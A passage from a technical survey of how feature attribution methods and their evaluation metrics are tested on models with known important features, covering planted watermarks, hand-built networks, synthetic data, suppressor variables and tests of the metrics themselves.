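A researcher can also change which attribution method scores best by changing the test's settings, while leaving the model and the explanations the same. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, note that a deletion test has several settings with no agreed value, and that papers usually report only one combination. They tried three values for the number of pixels removed at each step, three ways of filling them in (two kinds of random noise, and blurring), and scores with and without normalization. All 18 combinations are common in the literature.

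They then searched for combinations that favoured one method over the others. The table shows the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, for PneumoniaMNIST, a collection of small chest X-rays. KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP that uses only the model's outputs.

| Settings | LRP | Gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common choice | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
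| Chosen to favour the gradient | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

Each of the three methods can win. Some margins are small, but a paper could still print the winner in bold. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a researcher who tries a few settings and keeps the one that seems to work best has run the same search informally.

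On ImageNet, the gradient came first whichever method the search was meant to favour, and Wickstrøm and colleagues conclude that this dataset leaves less room for manipulation. Their averages cast doubt on that conclusion, because the gradient had the worst average rank on ImageNet over all the settings. Other methods must therefore have beaten it under some combinations that the search didn't pick.

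Those averages come from their proposed remedy, the Mean Resilience Rank. The tester chooses a set of reasonable settings, ranks the methods under each one, and averages the ranks. With three methods, the best gets 0, the next 1/3 and the last 2/3. Because the average includes every setting in the set, nobody can improve a method's result by picking the setting that favors it. Over all four datasets, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41, though the ranks varied so much between settings that the first two are practically tied.

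The choice of set can still decide the winner. On MNIST with one group of settings, filling in with noise ranks the gradient first, KernelSHAP second and LRP third, while blurring ranks LRP first, the gradient second and KernelSHAP third. If the set contained only these two combinations, the gradient would win with an average of 0.17, compared with 0.33 for LRP (lower is better). Over all 18 combinations, LRP wins with 0.22 and the gradient comes last with 0.41. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen set could make manipulation easier, and that the ranks depend on which methods are compared.

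The average also gives every setting equal weight, including blurring, which removed little information in Samek and colleagues' experiment. If a third of the settings share that weakness, a method can rank well partly because it did well on poor tests.

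## Building models whose important features are known

Researchers can only recognize a poor test of attribution methods if they know what the right result would have been. They don't know this for an ordinary photograph classifier, so they altered the training data, the model or both until they could say which features the output depends on. Some of these constructions identify the important features less reliably than others, and if the supposed ground truth is wrong, an attribution method that disagrees with it may be right.

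### Planting a feature that the model has to use

Suppose a cancer centre prints the time in the corner of its X-rays and a general hospital doesn't. Most patients at the centre have cancer, so a network trained on images from both places could learn to predict cancer from the timestamp or from visible tumours. High accuracy doesn't show which it learned, so we can't say whether a saliency map should highlight the timestamp.

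Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, removed this ambiguity by making the rest of the image useless:

1. Keep each image's original label with probability r, and otherwise flip it.
2. Add a new feature, such as a watermark, to the images whose new label is positive.
3. Train a network on the altered images and measure its accuracy on test images altered the same way.

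A network that ignores the watermark can't be right more often, on average, than the larger of r and 1 − r. For example, if r = 0.5 and the photographs show two similar seabirds, the common tern and Forster's tern, a coin toss in effect decides each photograph's label. Heads means a positive label and a watermark, and tails means a negative label and no watermark. The bird has no connection with the label, so a network that uses only the bird will be right 50% of the time. If a trained network labels 95% of the 200 test photographs in this experiment correctly, it must be using the watermark, because the chance of guessing at least 190 labels correctly is below 1 in 10⁴³.

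A network can also use the absence of a watermark. If it outputs "negative" because the corner has no watermark, an attribution method should highlight that corner. Zhou and colleagues therefore count the whole region that the alteration could have affected, in images of both classes. The network may use only part of that region, but it should get little or no information from outside it.

They trained 100 networks, each with one of five alterations: a watermark, blurring, or a change in brightness, hue or pixel noise. For the 70% of networks with accuracy above 95%, they measured what share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, fell inside the altered region. It should have been close to 100%, but none of the five methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) reached that consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. A random map would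 average 40%.

The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when it was absent, so they could mislead users about the reason for a negative prediction. SHAP also did better on conspicuous watermarks than on faint ones, although users need the most help with artifacts that are hard to see.

When r is above 0.5, the network can use both the bird and the watermark, and accuracy alone doesn't determine how to divide the credit. Zhou and colleagues used the Shapley rule to set a range for the split. Suppose r = 0.8 and the network is always right. The watermark raises accuracy from 50% to 100% if we add it first, and from at most 80% to 100% if we add it after the bird. The average gain is at least 35 points out of 50, so the watermark should get at least 70% of the attribution. SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values, but its attributions followed the expected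 decline as r rose only for watermarks, not for the other alterations.

For text, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The trained networks were over 97% accurate, so they had to be using the articles. The researchers first examined attention weights, which determine how much each position in the text contributes to the network's summary of it. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and got 8.6% of the attention. Their share may have been so low because an earlier layer had already mixed information between neighbouring words, so attention to "beer" could pass on information about the article before it. If so, a word's attention weight doesn't measure that word's importance.

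Rationale models, in which a selector picks some words and a classifier sees only those, did much better. Nearly all of them selected close to the best possible set of articles. In a harder version, the articles in one half of each review depended on the label and those in the other half were random. The rationales still consisted almost entirely of articles, but some models, especially those trained by reinforcement learning, picked random articles and missed informative ones. The design of a rationale model guarantees that the classifier uses only the selected words, but the classifier may still ignore some of them.

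A tester can also plant a trigger by training a classifier to give a chosen wrong label whenever a certain patch or pattern appears. If the output returns to normal when the tester removes the trigger, the trigger caused the wrong label. Casper and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers and tested 16 attribution methods in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. The methods often failed to reveal the triggers, even on images that contained them.

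### Rules that combine several objects

A classifier may rely on a single feature, such as a watermark, or combine several. Kim and colleagues, who criticized overlap tests for failing to separate the explanation from the model, built a benchmark called SMERF to cover both cases. Its images are 64 × 64 pixels, with white objects placed at random on a black background: a large box, a small box and the letter A or B. Any of the three may be missing, which gives 12 combinations.

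In simple reasoning, the output depends on one object. For example, it may be 1 if the large box is present and 0 otherwise. In complex reasoning, it depends on several. Under one complex rule, if the small box is present, the output depends on whether the large box is there too. If the small box is missing, the output depends on the letter:

| Small box | Large box | Letter | Output | What the map should highlight |
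|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A | 1 | Both boxes |
| Yes | No | B | 0 | Small box |
| No | Yes | A | 0 | Letter |
| No | Yes | B | 1 | Letter |

Kim and colleagues trained a network on each rule, then checked its accuracy on new images of every combination. They could confirm which objects changed the output by comparing images that differed in only one object. These checks give stronger evidence than high average accuracy, which a network could reach while getting a rare combination wrong.

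Kim and colleagues required more than half of the attribution to fall on the right objects. Under simple rules, most of the methods met this standard on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation didn't. Under complex rules, Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT barely met it. Some methods that met the standard on average failed it on particular combinations. Under the complex rules, only a version of LRP met it on every combination, and only for the rule that gives 1 when both boxes are present. When Kim and colleagues instead measured overlap and required an IOU above 0.5, no method passed on the complex rules.

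Even when the network followed a simple rule, irrelevant objects received attribution that should have gone to relevant ones. Integrated Gradients highlighted essentially every object in the image, whichever rule the network followed, so a user could not have worked out the rule from its maps. In the worst cases, attributions became even less accurate when photographs of baseball stadiums replaced the black background.

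For complex rules, however, the answer key depends on a choice about what should get credit. In the third row of the table, the output is 0 partly because the small box is missing, and adding a small box would change the output to 1. The key assigns no credit to this absence, and doing so would be hard because the box could have been anywhere. So even when we know a network's rule completely, the rule may not determine a single correct map.

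### Setting the weights by hand

SMERF establishes which objects a network uses, but not which pixels, since a network could recognize a box from its corners alone. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by setting every weight by hand instead of training the network.

Their main network determines which of several colours covers the most pixels in an image. Its building block detects whether a whole number x, such as the brightness of the red channel, equals a chosen number N:

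$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big), \qquad I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

The first formula gives 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Suppose N = 5. If x is 5, it is greater than 4 but not greater than 5, so the detector outputs 1 − 0 = 1. If x is 6, it is greater than both, so the output is 1 − 1 = 0. If x is 4, the output is 0 − 0 = 0. To detect a colour, the network adds the outputs of its red, green and blue detectors and subtracts 2, so three matches give 1 and two give 0.

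Later layers count the matching pixels, so every pixel of a target colour affects the output equally, and pixels of the other target colours lower it. With 17 layers and 675,033 weights, the network is comparable in size to a small trained network.

The researchers compared each map with the known pixels using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and counted 0.5 or more as a pass. Several results depended on the method's settings:

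- LIME passed or failed depending on the program that divided the image into segments. It passed with two of the three programs they tried.
- Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline but passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a grey so dark that it is nearly black (20 on a scale from 0 to 255).
- DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. It passed only when the test ignored signs.

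The result for Integrated Gradients is a problem for anyone using the method on photographs, which have no true background colour to choose. The result also means that a benchmark's findings apply to a method with particular settings, and changing one setting can reverse them.

AttributionLab acknowledges that passing on one network doesn't show that a method works on others. It takes a failure more seriously, because a method that is supposed to work on any network of a given type should work on this one. But a hand-built network can be unusual in ways that matter. The detector in AttributionLab's network outputs 1 when the brightness is exactly 5, and 0 at 4 and 6. A trained network would probably respond more gradually, so a method that has trouble with such narrow peaks might still do well in practice.

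### Removing parts of a drawn bird

Researchers can also train a network normally and then measure what it relies on. FunnyBirds, which Hesse and colleagues published in 2023, makes this possible with computer-drawn birds. As Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, describe it, each of the 50 classes has its own combination of parts, such as a particular beak and tail. To find out how much the network relies on the beak, the tester removes it from the picture, restores the background behind it and measures the fall in output:

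$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

Here S_j is the part, and x ∖ S_j is the picture without it. This deletion test avoids the usual problem of choosing what to fill in, because the tester knows what was behind the beak. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is not off-distribution. Each part's importance is measured on the trained network, so it remains correct even if the network misclassifies the bird or relies on an unexpected part.

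Redundancy can still make the answer key misleading, as it can in other deletion tests. If the network can identify a bird from either its beak or its wings, both parts get a score of zero.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach to other kinds of data. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, then into sequences of numbers by tracing each outline and recording its distance from the centre. They also made a table with three columns, in which the tester lowers one value by a hundredth of its range. In all, they compared nine methods, though not every method on every kind of data. The similarity score below is 1 when a method divides importance exactly as the key does:

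| Method | Silhouettes | Outlines as sequences | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

RISE covers random parts of an input and records the effect on the output. LORE generates inputs similar to the original and fits a decision tree to the model's outputs. KernelSHAP's score on the outlines was close to zero, possibly because it treated each of up to 1,251 points as a separate feature.

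No method came close to the answer key on the silhouettes, and the ranking depended on how the researchers compared the maps with the key. LIME had the lowest similarity to it but the best score, 0.932, on a second measure, which checks whether the relevant places score higher than randomly chosen ones. The gradient got 0.500 on that measure, the same as a random map. LIME's segments separated the bird from the background, which was enough for a high score on the second measure, but LIME didn't divide the importance correctly among the bird's parts. Researchers therefore still have to decide what kind of error matters, even when they know the right answer.

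### Computing the answer from a formula

If researchers generate a table of data themselves, they know its distribution exactly. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) used this to calculate Shapley values for trained models. The calculation requires the model's average output when only some of the features are known. Real data may contain no records similar enough to estimate that average well, but researchers can calculate it if they know the distribution.

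Researchers trained a neural network on features that had a correlation of 0.5 with each other and compared several methods' scores with the calculated Shapley values. The scores' correlation with the Shapley values was 0.93 for SHAPR, a version of SHAP for correlated features, 0.81 for ordinary SHAP and 0.71 for LIME. It was about zero for random scores and −0.13 for breakDown, which starts from the features with the largest effect on the output.

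SHAPR's lead depends partly on the definition of a missing feature. Suppose a model takes two features, x₁ and x₂, and outputs x₁. Both features have an average of 0 and the same spread, their correlation is 0.5, and both equal 1 in the record we want to explain. Someone who knows only x₂ would expect the output to be 0.5, because the correlation makes a high x₁ more likely. The Shapley rule then gives x₁ a score of 0.75 and x₂ a score of 0.25, although the model never uses x₂. If we instead treat missing features as independent of the known ones, the scores are 1 and 0.

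Liu and colleagues support both definitions, and following earlier work they call the first "true to the data" and the second "true to the model". They recommend the second for explaining why a model refused a loan, but their benchmark usually uses the first, which is what SHAPR tries to estimate. An answer key that credits a feature the model doesn't use is wrong by the standard of faithfulness.

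Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, used a simpler formula, in which each feature has its own separate effect on the outcome:

$$Y = \beta_0 + g(X_1)\beta_1 + \dots + g(X_p)\beta_p + \varepsilon$$

The function g determines the shape of the effects, each β determines the strength of one effect, and ε is random noise. For every record, the true contribution of feature j is g(x_j)β_j. The researchers trained 200 networks per setting and measured how closely each feature's attributions followed its true contributions across 1,000 new records. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT did well when the baseline was the average record, and so did the Shapley-based methods. Gradient × input did well on linear effects but worse on others. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad failed on every type of effect.

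The gradient did much better in another experiment, where only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome and the task was to find them. It was nearly perfect for linear effects and categories, and it often beat Integrated Gradients.

These results are consistent because a gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, which can differ from how much the feature contributes. Suppose a feature contributes x² to the output. Its contribution is 9 at both x = 3 and x = −3, but its gradient is 6 at x = 3 and −6 at x = −3, so the gradient is a poor estimate of the contribution. This is why Koenen and Wright object to an earlier benchmark that used gradients as the correct answers for methods that divide the output among features. A large gradient still shows that a feature matters, because a feature with no effect has a gradient of zero everywhere.

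The same mismatch probably explains the gradient's 0.980 in the table by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues. Their key records how the output changes when one value falls by 0.01, and for such a small change the result is almost proportional to the gradient. In the earlier model f = 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 2, lowering a by 0.01 lowers the output by 0.03, and lowering b by 0.01 lowers it by 0.01. The key therefore assigns 75% of the importance to a and 25% to b. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zero, correctly divides the output into 3 and 2, or 60% and 40%. The similarity score adds the smaller share for each feature, 60% and 25%, so Integrated Gradients scores only 0.85, while the gradient scores 1.

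### When the network didn't learn the rule

Koenen and Wright's answer key describes the formula that generated the data, but the attributions describe a network that had to estimate the formula from noisy examples. If a feature's effect is weak, the network may not learn it. A faithful method would then give the feature a score near zero, which would count as an error against the key. For this reason, Koenen and Wright expected even a good method to be less accurate on weak effects. Low accuracy on those effects could therefore be the fault of either the network or the attribution method.

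A network can also be perfectly accurate without using everything the designer intended. AttributionLab demonstrates this with a network trained on an unrealistically small set of two images. The first had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the edge, and the second had two round objects arranged similarly. The network classified both images correctly, and still did so when shown only the objects near the edge. When shown only the central objects, it did no better than guessing. An answer key that listed both objects in each image as important would therefore have been half wrong.

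The problem has affected published benchmarks. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to tell dogs from birds, each shown on a different kind of background. The network did well on the backgrounds alone, and they concluded that a correct map should highlight only the background. When Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data, it also did well on the animals alone. Either cue was enough, so a map that highlighted the animal wasn't necessarily wrong. Zhou and colleagues made a similar objection to Yang and Kim's 2019 benchmark, in which an object correlated with the background label was supposed to get high scores. A network could have classified the background perfectly without using the object.

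AttributionLab makes the same criticism of Zhou and colleagues, but it is weaker in their case. Their labels are coin flips, so only the planted feature can predict them, and a highly accurate network must be using it. The network could still rely on only part of that feature, such as one letter of a watermark. Zhou and colleagues' score allows for this because it measures how much attribution falls inside the altered region, whereas an overlap score would also require the map to fill that region.

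### Suppressor variables

Some features help a model predict its target without having any association with the target themselves. Statisticians call them suppressor variables. Suppose the brightness of a spot on a chest X-ray is the sum of the density of the tissue, z, and the exposure of the film, d. An empty corner of the film shows d alone, and the exposure has nothing to do with disease. A model can recover the density exactly by subtracting one brightness from the other:

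$$f = x_{\text{spot}} - x_{\text{corner}} = (z + d) - d = z$$

If z = 1 and d = 3, the spot has a brightness of 4, the corner has a brightness of 3, and the output is 1. The corner by itself contains no information about the patient, but setting it to zero raises the output from 1 to 4.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. By that standard, a map that highlights the corner is wrong. They worry that people use attributions to learn about the world as well as the model. A doctor who sees the corner highlighted might take it for a sign of disease.

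The opposing view follows from the definition of faithfulness. The model does use the corner, and its output would be wrong without it. A map that left the corner out would omit half of the calculation. The hospital also wouldn't learn from the map that cropping the images could ruin the model's predictions.

The dispute remains even under a definition that is "true to the data". Suppose z and d are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and equal variance. Someone who sees only the spot's brightness of 4 would attribute half of it to density and expect an output of 2. Someone who sees only the corner would expect an output of 0. The Shapley rule gives the spot 1.5 and the corner −0.5, so the corner still gets a nonzero score even though it has no association with the target.

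The corner, a suppressor, is independent of the disease but makes the model more accurate. It is an exception to a principle behind planted features, stated by Zhou and colleagues, that relying on a feature independent of the label always makes a model less accurate. The principle holds for their example, a white border added to randomly chosen images, because the border is unrelated to everything else in the picture. The "uninformative" features in the artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to check ROAR were suppressors of the same kind as the corner.

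## Testing the metrics themselves on known answers

Researchers built models with known answers mainly to test attribution methods, but the same models can test evaluation metrics. If we know which features a network relies on, we can write an accurate explanation and an inaccurate one, then check whether the accurate one gets the better score.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues present known answers as an alternative to testing metrics, since researchers can compare an attribution method's output directly with the known answer. This comparison works only on models built for the purpose. A hospital with an ordinary chest X-ray network has no known answers, so it has to use a metric and needs some reason to believe the result.

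### The argument

The argument for testing metrics on known answers has five premises:

1. For most models in use, nobody knows the correct attributions, so people choose between attribution methods by their scores on evaluation metrics.
2. A metric can give a worse explanation a better score. ROAR, for example, tends to favour smooth maps, and the randomization test tends to favour noisy ones.
3. Checks of reliability can't rule this out, because a metric can make the same mistake every time and two metrics can share a mistake.
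4. For some models, researchers know which features the output depends on without using any attribution method.
5. On such a model, a valid metric should score accurate explanations above inaccurate ones.

People should therefore test a metric on models for which the correct attributions are known before they trust its results on other models. Laboratories likewise try a new blood test on patients whose diagnoses they already know.

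Failing the test is more informative than passing it. If a metric is supposed to measure faithfulness on any network but scores wrong explanations above correct ones on a simple network, anyone who still wants to use it has to explain why the fault won't matter elsewhere. A pass shows only that the metric worked on that model and those explanations.

The fifth premise also requires that the metric and the answer key address the same question. A metric that tests predictions about small changes would seem to fail against a key that divides the output among the features.

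### How to run the test

1. Take a model whose important features we know.
2. Prepare explanations that range from correct to random.
3. Score each one with the metric, without using the answer key.
4. Compare the metric's order with the true order.
5. Repeat this with trained networks, with other kinds of error, and with explanations designed to score well without being accurate.

The true order of the explanations is easiest to defend if they all have the same kind of error in different amounts. If one explanation leaves out an important feature and another adds a useless one, people may disagree about which is worse. In their test of ROAR, Park and colleagues kept the kind of error the same by mixing increasing amounts of noise into the correct attribution.

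Suppose a network relies entirely on a watermark, and we prepare five maps, A to E, that place less and less of their attribution on it. We add a sixth map, F, which highlights only the bird. We designed F so that deleting the highlighted area produces an image so strange that the network's output collapses.

| Map | Attribution on the watermark | True rank | Metric's rank without F | Metric's rank with F |
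|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 70% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 50% | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 30% | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| E | 10% | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| F | 0% | 6 | – | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where n is the number of maps and d is the difference between a map's two ranks. For the first five maps, the squared differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.80. With F included, they are 4, 0, 1, 4, 0 and 25, so ρ = 1 − 204/210 = 0.03.

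The metric still ranks A to E in the same order, but someone who picks the map with the best score now gets the worst of the six instead of the second best. Testing only ordinary maps would not have revealed this problem, which matters because maps stop being ordinary once people try to raise their scores.

In a large test, an average can hide the same failure. If a metric ranks 100 ordinary maps perfectly but puts one worthless map ahead of them all, its ranking still has a 0.94 correlation with the correct one. Testers should report the results for adversarial cases separately.

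### Real explanations against random ones

The first systematic test of this kind for text avoided the need for an answer key. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, began with a conflict between two metrics. For one short film review, LIME's explanation came first of four on one metric and last on the other. To decide which metrics deserve trust, they defined a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

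$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Here u ≻ v means that explanation u is more faithful than v, and u ≻_F v means that metric F rates u as more faithful than v.

Since they didn't know the correct explanations, they used pairs of explanations in which one was very likely better. One explanation in each pair came from a real attribution method, and the other gave every word a random score. They proved that if each pair has a probability of at most ε of being in the wrong order, the measured diagnosticity is off by at most ε. For example, if 10% of the pairs were in the wrong order, a perfect metric would score 90%.

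They created 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers, BERT and a smaller convolutional network. The table shows the average diagnosticity and the number of times the tester has to run the model on altered text to score one explanation:

| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
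| Monotonicity (adds words from least to most important) | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation between a word's score and the effect of deleting it | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words to delete before the predicted class changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Whether deleting the top word changes the predicted class | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

The last metric scores so low mainly because of ties. Deleting one word rarely changes the predicted class, so the real and the random explanation usually get the same score, and a tie counts as a failure. The 8.1% therefore doesn't mean the metric tends to score random explanations higher than real ones.

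Chan and colleagues recommend always using comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which combine high diagnosticity with few model runs, but the evidence doesn't support so broad a recommendation. Two of the methods that supplied the "faithful" explanations, LIME and leave-one-out, work by removing words, as the recommended metrics do, so part of the agreement between metrics and explanations may be circular. We also can't tell how much of the 23% shortfall in diagnosticity comes from the metrics, because some of the real explanations may have been no better than random.

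Distinguishing real attributions from random scores is also an easy test. A metric that did not use the model at all, but rewarded explanations for highlighting emotional adjectives, would probably do better than chance on film reviews, because real attribution methods often highlight such words and random scores don't. When Hsia and colleagues later wrapped a classifier in a detector for incomplete texts, random words got high comprehensiveness scores. Comprehensiveness thus resembles the metric in the watermark example, which did fairly well on ordinary explanations but badly on an adversarial one.

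A metric's diagnosticity also varies a great deal between experiments. The average of 0.394 that Zhao and Aletras reported for comprehensiveness was also a diagnosticity score, measured on a normalized version of the metric. Normalizing can't explain the difference from 0.76, because it divides both explanations' scores for a text by the same number, which leaves their order unchanged. The ties in their version may explain part of the difference, as may their use of different attribution methods and partly different datasets.

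Chan and colleagues suggested that future work use a transparent model, such as a linear regression, whose correct explanation could serve as the ground truth.

### Editing a model to create the answer

Another way to get a reliable pair is to change what the model knows. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) did this in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* for explanations that language models write in words. Suppose we edit one copy of a model so that it treats Rihanna as a researcher, and another so that it treats her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation for the first copy and an unfaithful one for the second. Because both copies give the same answer, a metric can't identify the faithful explanation just by checking whether it fits the answer.

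They tested seven metrics on two language models, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, with four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects in a category and answering multi-step questions. Guessing would score 0.50, and no metric did significantly better on every task with both models. The most dependable metric rewords the explanation and checks that the answer stays the same. It scored above 0.50 in all eight cases, but significantly so in only five, and its highest score was 0.609.

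Some results depended heavily on the model. In one metric, the explanation is replaced with dots, and a large change in the output counts as a sign of faithfulness. In fact-checking, this metric identified the right explanation 82.4% of the time with Qwen but only 28.0% with Gemma. A result so far below 50% suggests a consistent bias toward the wrong explanation, not just noise. Tests on Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters showed no steady improvement with size.

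The form of the score also mattered. When the dots metric recorded only whether the answer changed, its result for fact-checking with Qwen fell from 0.824 to 0.008. Nearly every pair was probably a tie, as with the deleted top word.

This design assumes that the edits worked, but not that existing explanation methods are good. Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by measuring whether the edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. It nearly always did in fact-checking, but less than half the time in the analogy task. One metric scored 0.318 on analogies with Qwen and 0.939 with Gemma. Because the faithfulness labels are doubtful, we can't say which result is evidence against the metric.

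Even the successful edits are less certain than they look, because in the main experiments the researchers made them by stating the new fact in the model's prompt. A model may assign a sentence a high probability just because the prompt contains similar words, whether or not it used the fact to reach its answer.

### Mosaics of photographs

*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) uses mosaics of four photographs. Two show the class to be explained, such as a tabby cat, and two show other classes, such as a sports car. Positive attribution for "cat" should fall on the cats and negative attribution on the cars, so the tester can use the standard measures for classifiers. Suppose a map places 6 units of positive attribution on the cats and 2 on the cars, and 1 unit of negative attribution on the cats and 3 on the cars. Its precision is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75,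 and its specificity, the share of the attribution on the cars that is negative, is 3/(3 + 2) = 0.60.

The right answer here is an assumption. If the network recognizes sports cars partly by the road, and one of the cat photographs also contains a road, an accurate map could highlight it and lose points. Fresz and colleagues also didn't check whether their metrics ranked explanations of known quality correctly. They tested the metrics only for reliability, using two of the consistency checks from psychometrics that Tomsett and colleagues had introduced.

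A related design by other researchers could support such a check. It gives the network a separate output for each photograph in the mosaic, with no connection to the other three photographs. Any attribution for that output that falls on those three is certainly wrong, so a tester could make maps with increasing amounts of this error and see whether a metric ranks them correctly.

### Descriptions of single neurons

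The clearest tests of metrics on known answers come from a neighbouring field, where researchers explain what makes a single neuron, or unit, of a network respond. Each explanation is a short description such as "dogs", and a metric scores how well the description predicts which inputs activate the neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 such metrics.

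The introductory example is a neuron that responds only to pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, so the neuron is active on three of the six. Recall is the share of the activating images that fit the description. Precision is the share of images fitting the description that activate the neuron. IOU is the number of images that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

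| Description | Recall | Precision | IOU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall scores "animal", which is too broad, as highly as the correct description, "pet", and precision does the same for "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Only IOU scores "pet" above all the others. Perhaps the most common way to evaluate such descriptions is to show people the images that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the description fits. This measures only recall, so recall's failure to detect overly broad descriptions is a serious problem.

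Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two general tests. The missing-labels test starts with the correct description and randomly removes half of the inputs that count as fitting it. The extra-labels test randomly adds inputs until twice as many count as fitting. Both changes make the description worse, so the metric's score should fall. The required drop is more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A metric passes if its score falls by that much for more than 90% of neurons in both tests, on trained networks and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

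Five of the 18 metrics passed: IOU, the F1 score, ordinary correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve. Recall never fell in the extra-labels test. Accuracy did badly on both tests because most neurons are active on few inputs. If a neuron responds to 5 of 10,000 images and a description wrongly adds 5 more, accuracy only falls from 100% to 99.95%, while IOU falls from 1 to 0.5.

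The choice of inputs can also make a good metric less reliable. To save effort, some studies of language models draw half their test inputs from those that activate the neuron most strongly and the other half at random. In the extra-labels test, the correlation fell for 99.9% of trained neurons with ordinary sampling but for only 60.3% with this mixed sampling, because oversampling the strongest inputs makes the metric behave more like recall.

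Passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient, so the researchers also compared the metrics on neurons that a network was trained to use for a particular concept, such as those in its final layer. They scored each neuron with its correct description and with incorrect ones, then measured how well each metric separated the two groups, where 1 is perfect. The five metrics that had passed the earlier tests did best, from 0.877 for the correlation to 0.814 for both IOU and the F1 score. The best metric that had failed was close behind at 0.809, while recall got 0.672.

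This comparison uses the class a neuron was trained to detect as its correct description, but the neuron doesn't always respond to that class. In a network like the snow classifier, a metric would lose points for preferring "snow" to "wolf" as the description of the wolf neuron, even though the neuron responds to snow. The first pair of tests avoids this problem on simulated neurons, because those neurons match the concept exactly by construction.

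### The case for evaluating without ground truth

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, reject comparison with a correct answer as a way to evaluate explanations of models for tabular data. They argue that a good metric should follow three principles:

- Local contextualization. The score should take account of the particular input, because a model can behave differently on different inputs.
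- Model relativism. The score should take account of the model, so that an explanation can be good for one model and bad for another.
- On-manifold evaluation. The model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs shouldn't affect the score.

Deletion tests violate the third principle, and comparison with a human outline violates the second. For linear models, the usual answer key is the list of coefficients. Rawal and colleagues object that this violates the first principle, because every input's explanation is compared with the same key. They also point out that the usual formulas use only the order or the signs of the scores. Two models with weights (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.98) depend on the second feature to very different degrees, but any given explanation gets the same result for both.

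In their experiments on logistic regression, a simple model based on a weighted sum of the features, they used six such formulas. Which explanations scored best varied considerably between formulas, although all six used the same key. To see how this can happen, suppose the true weights are (3, 2, 1). The explanation (2, 3, 1) gets all the signs right but only one of the three ranks, while (3, 2, −1) gets all the ranks right but only two signs. A formula that counts correct signs scores the first explanation higher, and one that counts correct ranks scores the second higher.

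Their alternative, AXE, asks whether the features that an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output:

1. Take the n features with the largest scores, ignoring signs.
2. Find the k records in the dataset that are most similar to the input on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the input from its outputs for those records.
4. Repeat this for every input and report how often the prediction is right.

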